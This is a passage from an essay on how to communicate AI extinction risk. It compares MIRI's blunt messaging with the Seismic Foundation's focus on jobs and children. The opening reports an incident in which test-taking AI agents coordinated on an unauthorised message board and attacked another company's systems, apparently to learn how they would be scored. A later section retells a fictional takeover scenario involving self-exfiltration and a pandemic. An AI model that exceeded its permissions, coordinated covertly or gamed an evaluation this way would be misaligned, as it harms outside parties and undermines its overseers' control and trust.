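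The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score it.

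This incident gives communicators something close to a real instance of instrumental convergence. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and harming it did not appear to be their goal. They used other people's computers as a means of doing well on a test. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In a comment on the essay, a reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator could become useful ways of doing so. The reader had grasped the principle from the incident alone, without the paperclip thought experiment, although people who comment on the Effective Altruism Forum have often met the idea before.

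The incident is much better evidence than a thought experiment that AI agents can behave this way, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. A sceptic can accept all of METR's findings and conclude only that OpenAI should isolate its tests properly. The agents' motives are also partly a matter of interpretation, since the investigators had to infer them from what the agents wrote and did.

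In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Its staff thought nobody could really demonstrate the most worrying abilities yet, and that by the time somebody could, it would be too late. If they are right, communicators who rely on incidents will always describe a smaller danger than the one they have in mind.

Incidents can also become exotic when retold. In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year's cases of AI agents acting without permission. Borrowing from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, it described secret AI "civilizations" that started and died out over the summer, with agents that anointed leaders, sacrificed themselves and investigated their own mortality. Some of this may fairly describe what the agents wrote to each other.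 But a reader who had never heard of the break-in might well mistake it for the plot of a novel, and the example would then lose the main advantage of being real.

### Why scenarios are hard to tell

After Jacob Coxon resigned that month, critics complained that he never explained how AI would kill everybody. According to Ortutay and Chan, he replied on X that he needed to "work on" this and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

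He did not elaborate in the remark they quoted, but there are some good reasons why it should be difficult. A superintelligence would presumably choose a method that people had not thought of, so any method a person describes is probably the wrong one. Detail also makes a story more vivid and less likely at the same time. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the chance that everything happens as told is

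0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. That is compatible with a much higher chance of disaster by some route or other. But a critic needs to find only one implausible step, and an audience may then feel that the whole danger has gone away.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took this risk in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three of its chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) found several weak steps in the plot. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus also noticed that each obstacle in the story marks a place where people could make a takeover harder,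 for instance by tightening security at biology labs. That is useful for readers to learn, even if Sable itself is unbelievable.

Some details are also dangerous to publish. A fully convincing account of an engineered plague might help somebody make one. LessWrong eventually answered Roko's basilisk openly instead of banning it, but that doesn't mean people should publish everything. Yudkowsky's deletion drew attention because people had already read the post, but leaving a hazardous detail out of an article from the start attracts none.

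### The case for bluntness

MIRI has kept the most alarming part of its message and simplified the rest. Its *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The five headline points contain no thought experiment: AI will not stop at human ability, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, and a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this outcome.

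Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to preserve credibility by avoiding anything weird, a stricter form of Wildeford's advice. The communications strategy gives three reasons why she declined. First, many other organisations already use careful language, as do people who privately agree with MIRI, which left an opening for someone candid. Second, audiences are tired of political messaging and notice when somebody is managing them. Third, MIRI wants governments to stop the development of frontier AI worldwide, and only the full reason for such a large request could justify it.

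MIRI gives the last reason because it expects legislators to compromise on most AI laws until the laws no longer prevent anything. It thinks legislators will hold out for strong laws only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their own children's. MIRI accepts that some people will take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term, but it expects to keep a reputation for straight talk that will matter more later.

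This argument is coherent and doesn't depend on the paperclip thought experiment. A MIRI writer argued in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". On this view, communicators can sound alarming as long as they can defend their claims. The writer blamed the effort to meet that standard for MIRI's disappointingly small output.

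The weak point is the assumption that candour requires full confidence. A speaker can say bluntly that AI might kill everyone and that nobody knows how likely this is. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that everyone will die, which their argument has to support.

### How the book did

The book was the largest trial of the blunt message so far. It came out on 16 September 2025, and *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that it ranked seventh among print and electronic nonfiction and eighth among hardcovers. No total sales figure seems to be public. Advance orders had reportedly reached about 5,000 at one point, and MIRI (2025) wrote that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in.

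The book's title did not deter endorsers, who ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general. In *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a supporter admitted expecting far fewer people to endorse a book with that title. This is decent evidence for MIRI's belief that many people privately agree, although the endorsements don't show how undecided people react.

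MIRI described the press reaction as polarised, with some journalists calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Kraus, who had worked for an organisation that campaigned on AI policy, thought it vivid but unproven. In his view, it did not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, or what people would do in the years before such an AI existed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) were more hostile in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They had a stake in the matter, because they were replying to the claim that their own work will destroy the world, but they still judged the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

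Yudkowsky and Soares tried to head off the charge of exaggeration by writing, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Williams (2026), who writes mostly about the environment and had not planned to read the book, still called its title "hyperbolic" in *Book review*. The book averages 4.7 out of 5 stars from 78 ratings on Apple Books, but few people who disagree with the title would probably buy it.

The critics here mainly object to the certainty. That is a different fault from being weird, and a milder example would not fix it.

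Donations offer a less polite measure than reviews. MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years that December, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports the result:

| Donors | Number (approximate) | Share of the $1.8 million they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% |
| New | 195 | 38% |

With $1.6 million in matching funds, the total was $3.4 million, which made it MIRI's best fundraiser ever but was only 57% of the goal. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, gave another $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. So MIRI kept its access to large donors despite its blunt strategy. The count of 195 new donors is weak evidence of the book's effect, because "new" covers anyone who first became worried after 2019, and ChatGPT came out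 in the meantime.

It is also unclear whether the book changed the public conversation. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. But *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast episode with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, starts from the premise that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Both are impressions, and a count of articles could settle the matter. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. But politicians often praise books out of politeness, and MIRI itself thought it too early to judge. It hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

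### Jobs and children first

Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation assess the same situation and recommend almost the opposite. They argue that the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but then leads people to dismiss it, because reminders of death make them defensive. They would instead lead with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test.

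Their best argument is political. When voters don't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, and the AI industry has plenty of lobbyists. Campaigners therefore have to make voters care, which is easier if they start from worries voters already have. In the foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Clean air, wildlife and energy supply were also separate causes until campaigners joined them into a single environmental movement.

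Trippenbach and colleagues also respond to the concern that this abandons the larger danger. They argue that a scandal about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections, which regulators could then also use against catastrophic risks.

They also point out that warnings of mortal danger moved their own colleagues and others who now work on AI safety, so those people expect the warnings to move everyone else. The same selection problem makes recruits unreliable sources on how well recruitment works, and it should make MIRI's staff less confident in their own reactions as a guide to other people's.

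The main objection is that a softer message may win support for the wrong policies. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about present harms could stall at content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new powers over dangerous systems. Parents who wanted their children protected would have what they asked for and could stop campaigning. Worries about jobs might similarly end in retraining schemes. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how large the mismatch between policy and danger could be. It took place during a test inside a company, so a rule requiring companies to test models before release would not have prevented it and would have meant more such tests.

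Voters might also feel tricked if they learned that campaigners who talked about children were mostly worried about extinction, which is MIRI's point about audiences. The campaigners could reply that the harms to children are real and that nobody has to mention every worry in every speech. Lovely, in *Obsolete*, avoids the problem by refusing to choose between "an existing harm or existential threat" and writing about both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that this can work, since headlines about extinction did not make readers care less about immediate harms.

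Much of the disagreement comes down to which policies would be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt campaign has a 2% chance of winning a treaty that removes 80% of the risk, while a softer one has a 30% chance of winning audits and liability rules that remove 5% of it. The expected reductions are

0.02 × 80% = 1.6% and 0.30 × 5% = 1.5%

which is practically a tie. If the audits removed 10% of the risk instead, the softer campaign would be almost twice as good as the blunt one. If they removed nothing, as MIRI fears, it would be worthless however many voters it persuaded. A message test can help to estimate the chances of winning, but not how much risk a policy removes.

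The two groups also have different audiences. MIRI mainly addresses policymakers and their staff, then the advisers they rely on, particularly those with national security experience. Trippenbach and colleagues are looking for voters who might sign a petition or join a protest, and have identified two promising segments with about 51 million people across the five countries. A message that ranks last with the public can still persuade a senator's aide who has spent years thinking about nuclear war, but nobody has published a test of either message on people like that.
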